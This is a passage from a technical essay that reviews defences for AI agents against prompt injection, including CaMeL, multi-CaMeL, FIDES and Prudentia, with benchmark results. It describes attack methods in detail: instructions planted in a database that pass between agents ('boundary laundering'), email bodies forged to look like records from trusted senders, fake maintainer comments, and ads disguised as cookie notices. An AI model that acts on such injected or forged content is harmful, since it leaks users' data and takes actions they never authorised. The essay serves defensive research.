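The contract in the opening example passes through several AI systems, and protecting each one separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to three agents: one read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

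The first two agents in the chain correctly kept the planted text in variables. The coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planner read the summary as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data out.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering". It closely resembles the semantic laundering that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, but here the systems had labels and lost them at the handover. The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, any system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data has some request that will let that data influence another agent's plan.

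Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for the request and another for anything derived from a tool's output, which is passed with its label attached. The interpreter rejects any request that contains such data, so the agents cannot mix the two by mistake.

In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents exploited the handover between agents. The drop from 0.2% to zero may understate the benefit of multi-CaMeL, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents and an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. The benchmark has also become easy for some models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. On AssetOpsBench, the second channel reduced the share of completed tasks by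 another 3.2 percentage points on average. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design both CaMeL and multi-CaMeL, works for AI Sequrity Company.

People can cause the same failure with copy and paste, which multi-CaMeL does not cover. A summary loses its origin label when the procurement officer pastes it into a ticket. Pasting it into a request to an assistant is worse, because both CaMeL and FIDES trust the user's own message by default.

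A company could have its software treat pasted text as untrusted unless the user confirms where it came from. Tallam and Miller, of the company SentinelAI, propose permanently tagging everything extracted from a file that a user uploads. Both ideas need support from every program that handles the text, which is difficult when a company buys its email, ticketing and finance software from different suppliers. Within one supplier's software, linking a ticket to the labelled summary instead of pasting the words would avoid the problem.

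### Agent data injection

CaMeL's two models mainly separate instructions from data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no instructions because it forges trusted data. For example, an email reaches an agent as a record with several fields. The mail system fills in the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. An attacker can write a body that looks like the start of a second record, with a sender the user trusts. An ordinary program would read this as one email, but a language model may interpret it as two.

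The agent then carries out the user's own request using false facts. Måløy's forged tool result in Outlook relied on a similar trick. Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on coding agents, where an outsider's GitHub comment appeared to come from a project maintainer.

Researchers tested the defences with GPT-5.2, using 108 forged-data attacks and 935 ordinary injections. With no added defence, 49.1% of the forged-data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the ordinary injections. CaMeL reduced the success rate of forged-data attacks to 25.0% when it used its two models without policies, but the rate was still 23.1% with the normal policies. The researchers traced this to a bug that removed values' labels when the quarantined model extracted them, so the policies treated those values as trusted.

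CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how data influences a program's choices, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% with no added defence. A much simpler defence adds unpredictable codes to the names of genuine fields. With it, the agent completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, but 28.7% of the attacks got through.

These results seriously challenge the two-model design, but they also support using labels, since only full label tracking stopped the attack. They also show how much depends on the code, because a single missing label left the normal version little better than having no policies. The test did not include FIDES. Its planner would not normally see the forged record, because FIDES hides an untrusted email body in a variable, but its quarantined model could misread the record in the same way.

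Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's designers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the flaws in their own agents. CaMeL's designers had already conceded in their original paper, which Willison quotes, that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved." Earlier in 2026, two of them, Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, co-wrote *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues), which adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The team found that a fixed plan stops an attacker from adding new actions but not from supplying false information that decides which planned action comes next.

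In an example from Foerster and colleagues, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The agent's plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tested extra checks, such as asking an independent model to confirm what is on the screen, but they expect any such defence to reduce the risk without guaranteeing safety. It is hard to write a label policy for clicks because a click can do anything from closing a notice to approving a payment.

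Garby and colleagues found subtler gaps in how CaMeL protects secrets. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. If the variable stays the same, it reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose label tracking has machine-checked proofs. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off. For an office, this gap seems less urgent than forged data, because an outsider cannot normally write the planner's program.

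### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions?

CaMeL needs a policy for each tool that can do something important. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest three levels of control: agents could read low-risk data after a basic check, changes in the user's own workspace would need a quick confirmation, and payments and outgoing email would require strong approval. Willison is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

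The burden may be smaller than it sounds, because FIDES mostly relies on two general policies. One requires important actions to rest only on trusted data, and the other allows data to go only to people permitted to read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these two are enough for most practical situations. Someone who understands the business must still be responsible for deciding which tools count as important and which sources to trust.

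Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also make a good case that researchers have judged label systems unfairly. Many companies already require a person to approve every important action by an agent. Labels can reduce that work, because a person then needs to approve only the actions that break a policy.

Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES, gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can take them into account. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. With o3-mini and no approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1%, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every important action.

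The system reduces the number of approvals partly by asking the user to endorse a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can do all ten. But if an outsider has hidden an eleventh task in white text, the endorsement marks that task as trusted too. The system should therefore show the user the full text that the model will read, and a company should probably not accept endorsement of a text as approval for payments.

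Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that people would stop every harmful action. They acknowledge that frequent approval requests make people careless, and they leave the design of the approval screen to later research.

### A correct label on a false summary

A summary can still be false even when its label stops it from triggering an action. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which FIDES would then deliver. By default, FIDES also treats answers to the user as harmless, so its policies do not check them. The researchers did not count an attack as successful if it changed only the text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking secrets. Their result of zero successful attacks therefore does not rule out misleading summaries.

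Tallam and Miller raise a related problem, in which a summary repeats a hidden instruction and an employee carries it out. They propose a second scan of everything the AI shows people. That scan might catch a crude instruction, but not the vendor's false clearance.

Labels can help the person approving an action if the software displays them. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that an approval request show where each piece of data came from and how far to trust it. The finance officer would then see that the security clearance came from the vendor's contract, and would have a reason to check with the security team.

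Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that a system which isolates outside text will also ignore true claims, such as a genuine approval mentioned in their refund email. This is a real drawback, but a company can reduce it by having the department head approve refunds in the finance system, where the agent can look up the approval.
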